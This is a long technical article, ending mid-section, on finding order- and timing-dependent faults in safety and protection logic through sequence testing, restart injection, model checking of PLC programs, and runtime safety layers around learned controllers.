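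The guarantee also allows other events to occur between those in the sequence. Suppose a fault appears only if someone presses a button, an alarm condition begins and the button is then released. If the array puts the end of the alarm condition before the button's release, the test contains the right three-event order, but no alarm should sound when the button is released because the condition has already ended. A four-event array would also contain the order in which the condition lasts until after the release.

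### Ordered combinations of input values

Protection logic often responds to combinations of signals rather than single events. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023), which builds on a 2022 NIST report, extends the method to such combinations. The items being ordered are particular settings of *t* inputs, such as "alarm on and acknowledgement off".

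One example is a file system with two settings. A program can read or write, and it can start from the beginning of the file or from the last position. The failure occurs when a program fills the file from the beginning and then tries to write from the last position, which is now the end of the file. Six tests cover every combination of any two inputs. They miss the failure in their original order, but swapping the third and fourth exposes it. Reordering existing tests can therefore find new faults with almost no extra work, as long as nobody resets the system between tests.

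The paper proves that a test list contains every order of *s* combinations if and only if it can be cut into *s* consecutive parts, each containing all the combinations. For four on/off inputs, there are 24 settings of two inputs, and so 24² = 576 ordered pairs of settings. Running a suitable list of six tests twice covers all 576 pairs in twelve steps.

As with events, other combinations may come in between, and this matters for the alarm that an operator can acknowledge in advance. Let the first word in each pair be the alarm condition and the second the acknowledge signal. One complete pass through the four combinations could be:

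off/off → on/off → on/on → off/on

Repeating this pass three times covers every order of three combinations in twelve steps, yet the alarm works correctly throughout because each time the acknowledge signal is on alone, the next step turns it off and clears the latch. If the tester runs the second pass backwards, the steps off/on, on/on and on/off follow one another, and the alarm wrongly stays silent at the seventh step. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker also consider the stricter requirement that combinations follow one another directly. This is practical for a circuit with two inputs, because 13 steps can include all twelve direct changes from one combination to another.

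### Do a few events suffice?

Small arrays are useful only if most faults depend on the order of a few events. Reviews of failure reports support this assumption, according to NIST. When a failure involved a sequence of events, it generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another. NIST's guide does not give the number of reports that involved sequences or break them down by number of events.

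NIST researchers found that in one set of NASA failures, a single input value triggered 67%, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. These percentages measure how many values must be present together, not how many events must happen in order, so they do not show that testing three-event orders would expose 98% of sequence-dependent faults.

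The faults described so far in nuclear, railway and aviation systems give a mixed answer:

| Fault | What has to happen | Would a three-event array be sure to include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm acknowledged in advance | Button pressed, alarm condition begins, button released | Yes, if no other event cancels the effect |
| Boeing 777 motion sensor | One accelerometer fails, the unit restarts, another fails | Yes, if the testers simulate the right kind of failure |
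| Turkey Point self-test | A simulation begins, then a real signal arrives | Only with the right simulation and a long enough wait |
| Valve that stays open | Pressure rises and falls twice, the second fall within ten seconds of the first | No, because events repeat |
| Maintenance switches | Two changeovers, each within one processing cycle | No, because the changes are simultaneous |
| Railway point | Six events in order | No, because a three-event array need not put all six in the right order |

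These cases are not a random sample, so they can't provide a percentage. They do suggest that a three-event array is a sensible minimum for protection logic, but not a substitute for exhaustive testing. The Boeing case is encouraging because the array would have included a three-event order that the certification tests had not, but only if someone had listed a restart among the events.

Small arrays are also less suited to protection logic than to much ordinary software, because timers make the length of a delay important and redundant channels may all have to be in the wrong state before a failure is visible.

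### Random scheduling with a minimum chance of success

When a computer runs several tasks, or threads, at once, the order of their steps also depends on a scheduler, which decides which thread runs next. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheduler whose random choices have a known minimum chance of exposing a fault.

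The scheduler gives the threads random priorities and always runs the highest-priority thread that is ready. At a few randomly chosen steps, it moves the current thread down the list. Suppose that the program has *n* threads and *k* steps in total, and that the fault appears whenever *d* ordering constraints hold, such as "thread 1 reads the value before thread 2 writes it". Each run then exposes the fault with probability at least:

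1 / (*n* *k*ᵈ⁻¹)

The factor 1/*n* comes from the chance of giving the right thread the lowest starting priority. Each of the *d* − 1 priority changes then has about a 1/*k* chance of coming at the right step.

With three threads, 1,000 steps and two constraints, each run has at least a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding the fault. At that minimum, about 9,000 runs give a 95% chance of finding it, which takes two and a half hours at one second per run. A third constraint would lower the minimum to 1 in 3 million, so the method suits faults that need few constraints.

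The guarantee does not carry over directly to a PLC that runs one program in a fixed cycle, because the order of events there comes from the plant and the people around it. A test rig could treat the power supply, the operator and the maintenance staff as three threads, but the formula would underestimate the chance of finding a fault in a short test. If a fault requires three events from different sources to occur in a particular order, there are two constraints, and the formula gives 1/18 for a six-event test, although a random order triggers the fault with probability 1/6. The method is more useful for safety devices with a multitasking operating system, if the test team can control the scheduler.

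### Skipping orders that cannot matter

If two events affect separate parts of a system, their order makes no difference and one test can cover both orders. *SchedCheck* (Si and Zhang, 2026) uses this idea to find order-dependent behaviour in Scratch, a language in which children build programs from blocks. Each character in a Scratch program, called a sprite, can have its own scripts. When the program begins, these scripts start in the order in which the sprites are layered on the screen. A user can therefore change the result without editing any instructions, by moving a sprite forward or saving a copy with different layers.

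One of their examples is a game in which a ball moves to a paddle. If the ball's script starts first, the paddle detects the ball and records a catch. If the paddle's script starts first, it checks before the ball has arrived and records nothing.

SchedCheck identifies which scripts share data and runs the program once for each group of equivalent orders. If six sprites have one script each, and only two separate pairs of scripts share data, each pair can run in two orders, so four runs replace 6! = 720. If every script shares data with every other, all 720 runs are needed.

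Si and Zhang tested 224 student projects. At least 21% of those with concurrent scripts ended in a different state under some starting order. In a random sample of public projects, the figure was 17.6%. The tool also found all 32 faults in a benchmark that Si and Zhang had generated. The percentages count differences in behaviour, not confirmed mistakes, and Si and Zhang found that saved copies rarely produced these differences in practice. The rates come from beginners' games, so they cannot be used to estimate how often industrial logic has such faults.

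On 219 projects small enough to check fully, Si and Zhang compared their reduced set of runs with every possible order. The comparison exposed four mistakes in their rules about which scripts could affect each other, and after they corrected these, the two methods agreed. An engineer testing protection logic can make the same mistake by skipping an order because two functions look independent, particularly if they share a latch shown on another drawing. Comparing the reduced set with a full search on a small part of the system is a reasonable precaution.

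### Cutting the power on purpose

These methods test a restart only if it is on the list of events. Restart injection means cutting a controller's power at chosen moments, on a test rig where a wrong output can do no damage.

A restart test has five steps:

1. Put the controller and the simulated plant into a known state.
2. Begin a change of mode, such as automatic to manual, and cut the power before, during or after it.
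3. While the controller is off, change something that could really change, such as the position of a valve.
4. Restore the power and record the outputs from the first processing cycle.
5. Continue with a real demand for the safety function.

Recording from the first cycle matters because a fault may last only a short time. The level protection with a stored ratio of zero was disabled for only ten seconds after each start. The last step matters because a fault may also persist unnoticed after a restart. The Boeing unit worked properly after restarting until a second accelerometer failed, so it would have passed a test that ended with a successful restart.

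The number of tests is manageable. A controller with four modes has at most 4 × 3 = 12 direct changes between them. Cutting the power at three different moments for each change gives 36 tests. Running each test with and without a change in the plant gives 72, and using both warm and cold restarts gives 144. At five minutes per test, all 144 take twelve hours.

Testing at a fixed set of moments can still miss a short window. Suppose a mode change takes one second and the controller spends 10 milliseconds of it saving its retained values. A power cut at a random moment during the change has a 1% chance of interrupting the save, so an automatic rig would need 299 cuts for a 95% chance of interrupting it at least once. If engineers know when the save happens, they can time the cut to interrupt it instead.

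### Tests generated from a model

It can be hard to work out by hand which inputs will make a signal pass through several latches and timers. *Supporting structure-based test design using model checking* (Lahtinen, 2016) describes how VTT used a computer search to find such inputs. An engineer builds a model of the function block diagram and gives the search program a false statement, for example that one input can never affect a given output. The program finds a sequence of inputs that disproves the statement, and this sequence becomes a test.

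Lahtinen's smallest example has two blocks. One delays input 1 by a processing cycle, and the other gives an output only if the delayed signal and input 2 are both on. A test meant to show a change in input 1 therefore needs input 2 to be on in the cycle after that change. The search accounts for this delay, which a tester who considers one cycle at a time could easily forget.

To measure how well the tests found faults, Lahtinen made small changes to nine invented diagrams and eleven based on real industrial designs. Each changed version contained one fault, such as an AND block in place of an OR block or the wrong type of timer. A test set detected the fault if at least one output differed from the original. Lahtinen compared a basic set, which showed each path from input to output working once, with a stricter set that showed it working with the input both on and off:

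| Seeded faults | Basic tests | Stricter tests |
|---|---|---|
| All types, average | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong type of timer | 68% | 84% |

The stricter tests detected more than 97% of each of the other types of fault. Even tests designed with delays in mind missed about one timer fault in six. Still more demanding tests took over 13 hours to generate for one diagram but detected no more faults than the stricter tests. For comparison, Lahtinen cites an earlier study of an industrial system in which generated tests found 82% of the known faults and manual tests found 35%.

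These percentages describe faults that someone added to a design assumed to be correct. The faults in Pakonen's catalogue were in the original designs, and if tests are generated from a faulty design, their expected results will match its faulty behaviour. For the railway point, the expected result could be that the point stays locked, so a controller that kept it locked would pass. As Lahtinen acknowledges, a person who knows the requirements has to check the expected results.

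The search can also show that no test exists. This happened for most of the required tests in Lahtinen's industrial diagrams, largely because of special features of the manufacturer's blocks. He notes that this result can also indicate a design fault. Such a search would reveal the mismatch between the five-second pulse and the longer delay that follows it.

### A trial on a nuclear sensor

The NRC accepts testing alone only if it covers every combination and sequence of inputs. A team from Virginia Commonwealth University, working with NIST for Idaho National Laboratory, investigated whether a much smaller set could provide comparable evidence. *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial on a digital pressure sensor of the kind a nuclear plant might install. The sensor's code came from an unmanned aircraft's autopilot,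 where it had been used for years.

The team chose four to seven representative values for each input, including extreme ones, and generated tests that covered all combinations of two inputs, then three, and so on up to six. They ran the tests on the real device at about one every 0.4 seconds. The report's figures for the two functions add up to 13,411 tests, although the total it gives, 9,748, is the number for only one of them.

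The tests revealed three defects that the team had not planted:

- A noise filter did not check for division by zero.
- The same filter did not check for numbers too large to store.
- The function that calculates pressure accepted readings outside their valid range.

Testing inputs two at a time revealed all three defects, and larger combinations found no new causes. But all three defects concern values, not the order of events. Some of the failing tests also gave the filter enormous negative numbers for quantities that should describe the amount of noise. Elks and colleagues did not establish whether the sensor could reach those states in service, and say the consequences are hard to judge without knowing the system around it.

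In one part of the trial, the team checked that the sensor's program called its internal functions in the right order, first while reading its calibration data and then while measuring pressure. All the checks passed. They tested the intended sequence with different data, but did not vary the order of outside events such as power cuts or maintenance.

The filter tests had an advantage in finding hidden faults because they set the filter's stored values directly, as if they were inputs. A team could test a retained latch the same way, without first finding the history that turns it on. If a test failed, the team would then have to work out whether any real history leads to the state it had set.

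Elks and colleagues had prepared about 42 versions of the code with known faults but had not yet run the tests on them, so the trial gives no detection rate. Members of the team later concluded that the method can cover combinations of inputs and states economically and systematically (Jayakumar, Kuhn and colleagues, 2021). That supports using it to find faults caused by combinations of values, but neither study shows that it can replace a full test of sequences.

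### A plan for six events

The railway point makes a good test case because its fault is known. The six events, with the letters that NIST uses in its ten-test array, could be:

- *a*: a request moves the point to end B
- *b*: conflicting requests begin
- *c*: the conflict ends, leaving only a request for B
- *d*: the controller loses power
- *e*: staff move the point by hand to end A
- *f*: the controller restarts

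With these labels, only three of NIST's ten tests are possible. In the other seven, the controller restarts before it has lost power or the conflict ends before it has begun. None of the three possible tests contains the faulty sequence, *a d e b f c*. Even if a team repaired the other seven, three-event coverage would not guarantee a test with all six events in that order.

For a system this small, it is better to test every possible order. Of the 720 orders, only 180 put the power loss before the restart and the start of the conflict before its end. The controller can't move the point without power, which reduces the 180 to 120. At least two of these expose the fault, because a controller without power cannot detect whether the hand movement or the conflict came first. Running all 120 is certain to find the fault, provided that the testers start from the right state and check at the end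 whether the point can move.

A full plan would then add what a list of orders leaves out:

| Stage | Tests | Time | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible orders, from a known starting state | 120 | 10 hours at 5 minutes each | Every order in which each event happens once |
| The same orders, shuffled, without clearing the memory between tests | 120 | 10 hours at 5 minutes each | Effects of earlier tests |
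| The same orders, with one of the five gaps changed at a time to each of three chosen lengths | 1,800 | 15 hours at 30 seconds each on an automatic rig | Faults that depend on one short or exact delay |
| Longer random sequences with repeated events | 300 | 25 hours at 5 minutes each | A 95% chance of finding any fault that appears in at least 1% of such sequences |

In the third stage, one gap should be shorter than a processing cycle, one slightly longer, and one close to the length of any timer in the logic. If the logic contains several timers, the team will need more gap lengths. A fault that requires two exact delays at once could still go undetected.

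With twelve events, the first stage would have to start from 479 million orders, and ruling out the impossible ones may still leave too many. In that case, the team could use Kuhn and colleagues' set of 86 tests, which together cover every four-event order. Running them would take about seven hours, not counting repairs. The team could then add by hand the longer sequences that operators and maintenance staff consider plausible.

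## Can model checking prove that no bad sequence exists?

Model checking can prove that no sequence of events violates a stated requirement, but the proof applies to a model of the logic, not to the installed system. A model checker is a program that searches every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of events that leads to the violation. If it finishes the search without finding a violation, no sequence of any length can cause one in the model. Ordinary testing can rule out every bad sequence only for very small devices.

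### The one-minute pulse as a state machine

The nuclear design with the one-minute pulse is small enough to check by hand. A signal called CRITERION should start a command called ACT, which lasts up to a minute and ends early if CRITERION goes off. A pulse block followed by an AND gate does this. The block starts a pulse when CRITERION comes on, and ACT is on while the pulse and CRITERION are both on.

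To turn the blocks into states, an analyst asks what the logic has to remember from one processing cycle to the next. Here it must remember whether CRITERION was on and how much of the pulse is left. Let *n* be a counter that is above 0 while the pulse is on, and shorten the pulse to three cycles:

- If *n* is above 0, it falls by one, whatever CRITERION does.
- If *n* is 0 and CRITERION has just come on, *n* becomes 3.
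- Otherwise *n* stays at 0.

CRITERION is an input, so the model lets it be on or off in any cycle. Each state therefore has two possible successors. Starting from (off, 0), the search reaches seven states:

| State (CRITERION, *n*) | Next state if CRITERION is off | Next state if CRITERION is on |
|---|---|---|
| (off, 0) | (off, 0) | (on, 3) |
| (on, 3) | (off, 2) | (on, 2) |
| (off, 2) | (off, 1) | (on, 1) |
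| (on, 2) | (off, 1) | (on, 1) |
| (off, 1) | (off, 0) | **(on, 0)** |
| (on, 1) | (off, 0) | (on, 0) |
| (on, 0) | (off, 0) | (on, 0) |

In words, the requirement is that ACT must be on as soon as CRITERION comes on. Pakonen writes it in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states:

G (¬CRITERION ∧ X CRITERION → X ACT)

G means "at every state", and X means "in the next state". The other symbols are ordinary logic: ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", and → is "if … then". The formula means that at every state, if CRITERION is off now and on in the next state, ACT is on in the next state.

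Only the transition in bold breaks the formula. The shortest path to it is the counterexample:

| Cycle | CRITERION | *n* | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 0 | off |
| 2 | on | 3 | on |
| 3 | off | 2 | off |
| 4 | off | 1 | off |
| 5 | on | 0 | off |
| 6 | on | 0 | off |

In cycle 5 the block is still finishing its first pulse, so it does not respond to the new signal. By cycle 6 CRITERION is no longer new, so ACT stays off until CRITERION turns off and on again. NuSMV, the free model checker that VTT uses, found the one-minute version of this sequence in 0.04 seconds.

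If the designer changes the block so that it can start a new pulse in the same cycle that the old one ends, the bold entry becomes (on, 3). None of the 14 transitions in the table then breaks the formula any more, which is a complete proof for this small model.

### How a search covers 10³⁸ states

One of Pakonen's examples has 3.3 × 10³⁸ reachable states, far too many to check one by one. The model checker NuSMV found the fault in this example in 5.1 seconds because it works with whole sets of states. In a model with 100 on/off variables, the condition "switch 1 is off" describes 6 × 10²⁹ combinations without listing any of them. NuSMV stores such conditions as binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes/no questions that share their common parts.

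The search repeats one calculation. Let *R*₀ be the set of starting states and Next(*R*) the set of states that the model can reach from *R* in one cycle:

*R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*ᵢ ∪ Next(*R*ᵢ)

When a round adds no states, the set contains every reachable state. In the three-cycle example, *R*₄ contains all seven reachable states, so the next round adds none.

Pakonen's published run times range from 0.04 to 14 seconds on an ordinary processor. The catalogue adds the sizes of the original models:

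| Design | Blocks | Reachable states | Time to find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two functions that lock each other permanently | 17 | 1.4 × 10⁶ | 0.38 s |
| Two-channel inhibit | 118 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 s |
| Start and stop pulses that overlap | 156 | 3.3 × 10³⁸ | 5.1 s |
| Measurement that falls too far within one cycle | 60 | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 8.6 s |
| Start and stop together when sensors disagree | 19 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 14 s |

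The design that took longest to check has only 19 blocks, so size doesn't predict run time well. These are all times to find a fault. Proving that no fault exists can take longer because the search can't stop early.

A bounded search is often faster. A solver checks one large logical formula to determine whether any violation exists within a fixed number of steps. In the three-cycle example, the search finds the fault only if the limit is at least four steps. If the model used 50-millisecond cycles and the full one-minute pulse, the fault would be 1,201 steps away, and a search limited to 1,000 steps would miss it.

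VTT found seven of its 66 nuclear issues by bounded search, in models with up to 4.5 × 10²⁸ states, and Pakonen reports that none took longer than 2.3 seconds. A bounded search also found the railway fault. A counterexample from a bounded search is as valid as one from an unbounded search. But if the railway search had found nothing, the engineers would have known only that no sequence within the search bound locked the point.

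Induction can sometimes extend a bounded search to a full proof. The tool checks the first few cycles, then checks that no single cycle can lead from an acceptable state to a violation. The second check also considers states the controller can never reach, so the proof can fail even when the design is correct. For example, two counters that receive the same pulses should reach their limit together. They are always equal in practice, but the check may start with one at 3 and the other at 5, in which case they reach the limit at different times.

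In *ESBMC-PLC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) measured this weakness in their own tool, which checks ladder diagrams, a PLC language based on relay circuits. They generated two families of programs whose correctness depends on a longer history. The tool found every planted fault, including one that needed 47 cycles, but proved none of the correct versions. NuSMV, which computes the reachable states, proved all of them in 16 seconds or less. This is a good reason to prefer a full search of the reachable states for sequence-dependent faults whenever that search finishes.

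### Practice in Finland and at CERN

VTT usually can't translate a nuclear program automatically, because manufacturers don't release the source code of their blocks. Its experts build a model of each block from the manufacturer's description, connect the blocks in a graphical program called MODCHK, and write the formulas from the written requirements. MODCHK plays each counterexample as an animation on the diagram, and the analyst has to decide whether it comes from a design fault or from a mistake in the model or formula.

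The analyst often also looks for a more likely version of the scenario. In one counterexample for the setpoint design, the operator pressed reset in the exact cycle when the temperature returned to normal. The analyst found that an earlier reset caused the same failure without exact timing.

A few types of formula did most of the work. Pakonen counted how many of the 66 issues each had revealed:

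| Formula | Meaning | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| G (*p* → *q*) | Whenever *p* is true, so is *q* | 13 |
| G (*p* ∧ X *q* → X *r*) | If *p* is true now and *q* next, then *r* is true next | 10 |
| G ¬*p* | *p* never happens | 8 |
| G (*p* → O *q*) | *p* happens only if *q* is true or has been true before | 5 |
| AG EF *p* | From every reachable state, *p* can still become true | 2 |

The one-minute pulse formula is of the second type. The fourth type can catch a safety action that starts without a reason, and the last type can catch logic that has frozen permanently.

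Model checking entered Finnish nuclear practice in 2008, when the radiation and nuclear safety authority, STUK, commissioned VTT to check selected protection functions of the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor. The utility Fortum then used the method for the control systems at Loviisa, where the results led to changes in the reactor trip and power control systems. Fennovoima had VTT check the Hanhikivi safety functions while they were still general diagrams, before anyone had designed the control equipment. By 2021, according to Pakonen, model checking was standard practice in the Finnish nuclear industry.

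Pakonen helped develop the method and is enthusiastic about it, but the customers also supported it. STUK told Pakonen and colleagues that model checking finds defects that a test facility may have no practical way to reproduce. Fortum valued finding defects early because late changes to a nuclear safety system need internal approval and, if they are major, the regulator's approval too. Pakonen and colleagues thought an analysis could take a few days with the checker built into the design tools, provided that the requirements were clear. Fortum considered the biggest practical obstacle to be that they often weren't.

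CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also uses model checking in practice. Its engineers have applied it to PLC software, and their tool, PLCverif, has been in production since 2019. Neither Pakonen and colleagues nor Dantas and colleagues report how many faults CERN has found, so the Finnish projects are better evidence about real designs.

PLCverif is useful for checking other tools' results. Dantas and colleagues ran it with NuSMV on 207 versions of benchmark programs, and it agreed with ESBMC-PLC on every one. Both found 124 safe and 83 faulty. The two tools translate programs differently and use different search engines. However, most of the programs were small, and the ESBMC-PLC team had written most of the set.

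### A proof covers only the stated requirement

The repaired one-minute pulse satisfies its formula, but it can still produce a command that lasts only one second. Suppose CRITERION comes on briefly, then returns for good after 59 seconds. The first pulse has one second left, so ACT comes on at once, as the formula requires, and goes off a second later. If the command operates a valve that needs ten seconds to open, the valve will fail to open even though the proof is correct. The engineer would have to add a requirement for the minimum length of the command.

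The written requirement can also be wrong. Two of the issues that Pakonen and colleagues list were errors in the requirements rather than the logic, one of them about timing. VTT found both errors because someone investigated a counterexample. If a design satisfies a mistaken requirement, model checking produces no counterexample, so nothing prompts anyone to re-examine the requirement.

Model checking can miss a fault because nobody has thought to write a requirement that rules it out. VTT checked for the output that switches on and off repeatedly only after a separate research study had revealed a related fault. The analyst then wrote a formula forbidding repeated switching, and a bounded search found the sequence in a model with 2.6 × 10⁶¹ reachable states. Even a complete proof of all the other requirements would not have revealed this fault.

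A formula can also be true but useless because its condition never occurs in the model. For example, "If the tank is full, the alarm sounds" is true in any model where the tank never fills. Dantas and colleagues therefore check whether each formula's condition can occur. Two of the 207 formulas had conditions that never occurred.

### Events the model leaves out

A model checker considers power loss only if the model includes it. For the railway point, the model needs an outage that can begin in any cycle, and it must allow the point to be moved by hand during the outage. Without the outage, a retained latch behaves exactly like an ordinary one, and the search could then produce a proof that holds only for a controller that never loses power.

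Leaving out the plant, by contrast, makes a proof stronger than necessary. The measurements in VTT's models can jump to any value in any cycle, so the search includes everything a real plant could do and much that it could not. This also causes false alarms. In 14 of the 66 issues, the counterexample needed unlikely or even impossible measurements, and the analyst could not find a more realistic version. Adding limits on the measurements removes such scenarios, but a wrong limit may also hide a real fault.

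The same choice arises with operators. Pakonen's catalogue includes two designs from a 2026 paper on how to model them. One is the design whose output keeps switching while the operator holds down "close". In the other, a rapid series of back-and-forth commands leaves a "done" signal permanently on. Neither fault would have appeared in a model where operators release buttons promptly and never change their minds. But some limiting assumptions are reasonable. For one mode selector, VTT assumed that two commands could not come on in the same cycle. Anyone who later connects a computer that can send both at once has to repeat the analysis.

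Model checking is harder when several controllers run on separate clocks. Buzhinsky and Pakonen (2020), in *Timed model checking of fault-tolerant nuclear I&C systems*, studied a reactor protection system with four redundant divisions. One set of computers reads the sensors, and a second set collects their votes and commands the shutdown. Each computer runs on a 50-millisecond cycle, but the cycles do not start together, and network messages can take up to 150 milliseconds. A voting computer may therefore use a value that is more than one cycle old. A model in which all the computers step together leaves out some of the timing combinations that can occur.

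Buzhinsky and Pakonen's timed model gives each computer and connection its own clock. One requirement was that if any division measured high pressure continuously for 150 milliseconds, a shutdown command would follow within 300 milliseconds. The checker found a violation. The requirement held when it was changed to apply only if all four divisions measured high pressure, even though the model allowed one division to fail. They tried 48 requirements, allowing an hour for each, and concluded that timed checking is feasible but that proving a requirement is often still too demanding. Pakonen later wrote that bounded search had been the only workable method for the timed requirements.

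Even a single controller can violate a timing assumption. Dantas and colleagues proved that a timer would respond within 50 milliseconds if every cycle lasted 10 milliseconds. When they then ran the real timer code with one 40-millisecond cycle, it took 80 milliseconds to respond.

### When the tool misreads the program

A mistake in translation can produce a false proof. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes an extreme case in an earlier version of the tool, which opened ladder diagrams saved in a graphical format without reporting an error but dropped all their logic. Every output stayed off, so a requirement such as "the pump must not run when the pool is empty" always held, and the tool reported the program as safe.

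The new version read the diagrams and reported that three programs were safe, including a controller for a stairwell light. One requirement allowed the light to be on only if the motion sensor or a button setting was on. But a timer keeps the light on for 20 seconds after someone has passed, so the requirement is false. A later version of ESBMC-PLC found a two-cycle counterexample in which the sensor turns on and then off while the light stays on. The earlier result was wrong because the tool had skipped the timer, according to the team's list of defects.

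That list has 17 entries from the tool's development, and six of them could have made it prove a false claim. The team fixed those six or made the tool reject the affected programs. No single kind of check found most of the defects. Comparison with other software, including an executable definition of the ladder language that *K-ESBMC* (2026) describes, exposed the skipped timer. Reading the code exposed several others.

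The current tool also compares its translation with the output of MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler. The two matched on all 104 programs tested from public GitHub projects. But the comparison covers only one cycle, so it could miss an error in how a timer behaves over several cycles. Timers and counters matter most for many sequence-dependent faults, yet only 13 of the tool's 127 correct safety proofs on its benchmark involved one.

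VTT builds its models by hand, without this kind of software, but they can still contain the same kind of mistake. For one Olkiluoto device, VTT's experts translated about 2,500 lines of hardware code by hand. If a manual describes a timer wrongly, the model will be wrong too. An analyst has a good chance of noticing such a mistake when it causes a false alarm, but a false proof leaves nothing to investigate.

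### A correct program on a smaller processor

The program can also behave differently on the hardware that runs it. *ESBMC-Arduino*, by Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), describes a tank alarm that should sound when the tank is 80% full. The program multiplies a sensor reading from 0 to 1,023 by 100 to calculate a percentage. The checker proves that the alarm works on a 32-bit processor.

Many small Arduino boards store whole numbers in 16 bits, with a maximum of 32,767. At a reading of 898, the tank is about 88% full, but the program multiplies 898 by 100, and the result, 89,800, is too large to store. It wraps round to 24,264, and the program calculates 23%. The highest percentage this board can calculate is 32, so the alarm would never sound. One ordinary test with a full tank would expose this fault, which the proof on the 32-bit model did not reveal.

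Even with the model set to 16 bits, the tool reported arithmetic errors in 54 of 123 real programs, and all 54 were false alarms. A typical one needed a sensor reading of −32,764, which the hardware cannot produce. Limiting the readings to 0–1,023 removed every false alarm, but the tool still could not prove those 54 programs free of arithmetic errors. It proved 32 of the 123 free of them and left 91 undecided. None of the programs turned out to have a real error of this kind, so the problem may be rare in such code.

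### When AI writes the program or the proof

Recent projects combine AI with these checks. *SemaPLC* (2026) presents an AI agent that writes PLC programs, which must then pass verification. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct a program from recordings of its inputs and outputs, and also uses verification. Reconstruction could help with old controllers whose source code is lost, but recordings contain only the sequences that happened. A reconstructed program could match every recording and still behave differently from the original after an outage that was never recorded.

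The clearest measurements so far come from Kim and colleagues, who tested programs written by language models in simulated plants. The programs often failed there after passing simpler checks. One got stuck waiting for the wrong signal, and even a stronger checker would have passed it, because the properties to be checked contained the same mistake.

Dantas and colleagues also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write and review parts of ESBMC-PLC's code and to review the proofs before the human co-authors checked them. They do not report how many mistakes Claude made or caught. No proof-checking program has verified their central proof that the translation matches the ladder diagram.

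If AI makes models and formulas easier to write, more plants could use the method, because writing formulas is one of its hardest parts. Engineers would still need evidence that the check can fail when it should. Dantas and colleagues tested this by reversing one output before repeating each comparison with the compiler. All 223 repeated comparisons on their benchmark detected the change. Engineers could test the check of a safety requirement in the same way, by putting a known fault, such as the railway point's retained latch, into the model and confirming that the checker finds it.

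## How could a safety layer around a learned controller acquire the same faults?

A safety layer can acquire sequence-dependent faults if it needs memory, as most practical layers do. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. Engineers usually can't prove that such a controller is safe in every situation, so they put separate logic between it and the machine. This safety layer checks the controller's commands and can change, block or replace them.

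### Switching and filtering

The Simplex architecture is a safety layer with a trusted backup controller and a decision module, which switches from the unverified controller to the backup when danger is near. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a ground rover whose backup simply brakes as hard as it can. At speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs this distance to stop:

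*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

The backup can prevent a collision only if it takes over while every obstacle is further than *d* from the rover. The decision module therefore predicts where the next command would take the rover, and switches to the backup if the backup could not stop the rover in time from there.

A safety filter adjusts the command instead of switching controllers. It usually picks the safe command closest to the one requested. Let *h*(*x*) measure how far the state *x* is from the limit, with negative values meaning that the system has crossed it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses a condition of this form, with *γ* between 0 and 1:

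*h*(*x*ₖ₊₁) ≥ *γ* *h*(*x*ₖ)

If *γ* is 0.9 and a vehicle is 10 metres from the limit, it must still be at least 9 metres away after the next cycle and at least 8.1 metres away after the second. The distance can shrink but never becomes negative.

Safety layers can also supervise people. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, it levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up after a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn.

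### What the safety proofs assume

The proofs work by induction. The system starts in a safe state, and in every cycle the layer chooses a command that leads to another safe state, so the system always stays safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes three requirements for this in a design for driverless cars. The layer's checks must be sound, the car must start in a state from which a safe action is always available, and the layer must operate only in the conditions its proof covers.

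Three further assumptions matter for order and timing. The first is that the safety layer runs in every cycle. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) point out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the unverified controller. If an operating system crash also stops the decision module, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

The layer must also know the current state. Phan and colleagues assume it does, and note that reconstructing the state from past measurements is error-prone.

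Finally, the layer must switch in time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this with a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering commands and let the decision module respond. When the module predicted one 50-millisecond cycle ahead, the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs of an idealised simulation. With the same setting, the real robot deviated by 5 to 11 metres because the model left out effects such as wheel slip. Predicting 15 cycles ahead kept the real robot within 0.69 metres of its path.

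A restart begins the induction again, so the proof covers what follows only if, at the restart, the system is in a safe state and the layer's memory matches that state.

### The case for immunity

Hobbs and colleagues describe a safety layer as a function of the present state and the requested command. Such a function stores nothing, so it can't contain a sequence-dependent fault. It may still produce wrong outputs, but a test with the right inputs will reveal them.

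Building layers this way has good mathematical support. A shield is a safety layer that engineers compute from a formal safety rule and a model of the surroundings. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues explain in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) that a shield with complete, up-to-date information never needs memory, as long as its model's state includes everything relevant to the rule.

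The argument also partly applies to layers that have memory. Suppose a decision module stores the fact that the backup is in control, and a restart erases it. The learned controller takes over near the limit, but the module still checks the controller's first command and switches straight back if that command is dangerous. The lost memory then causes only some unnecessary switching. A dangerous failure would require the check to fail as well.

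### Where memory comes back

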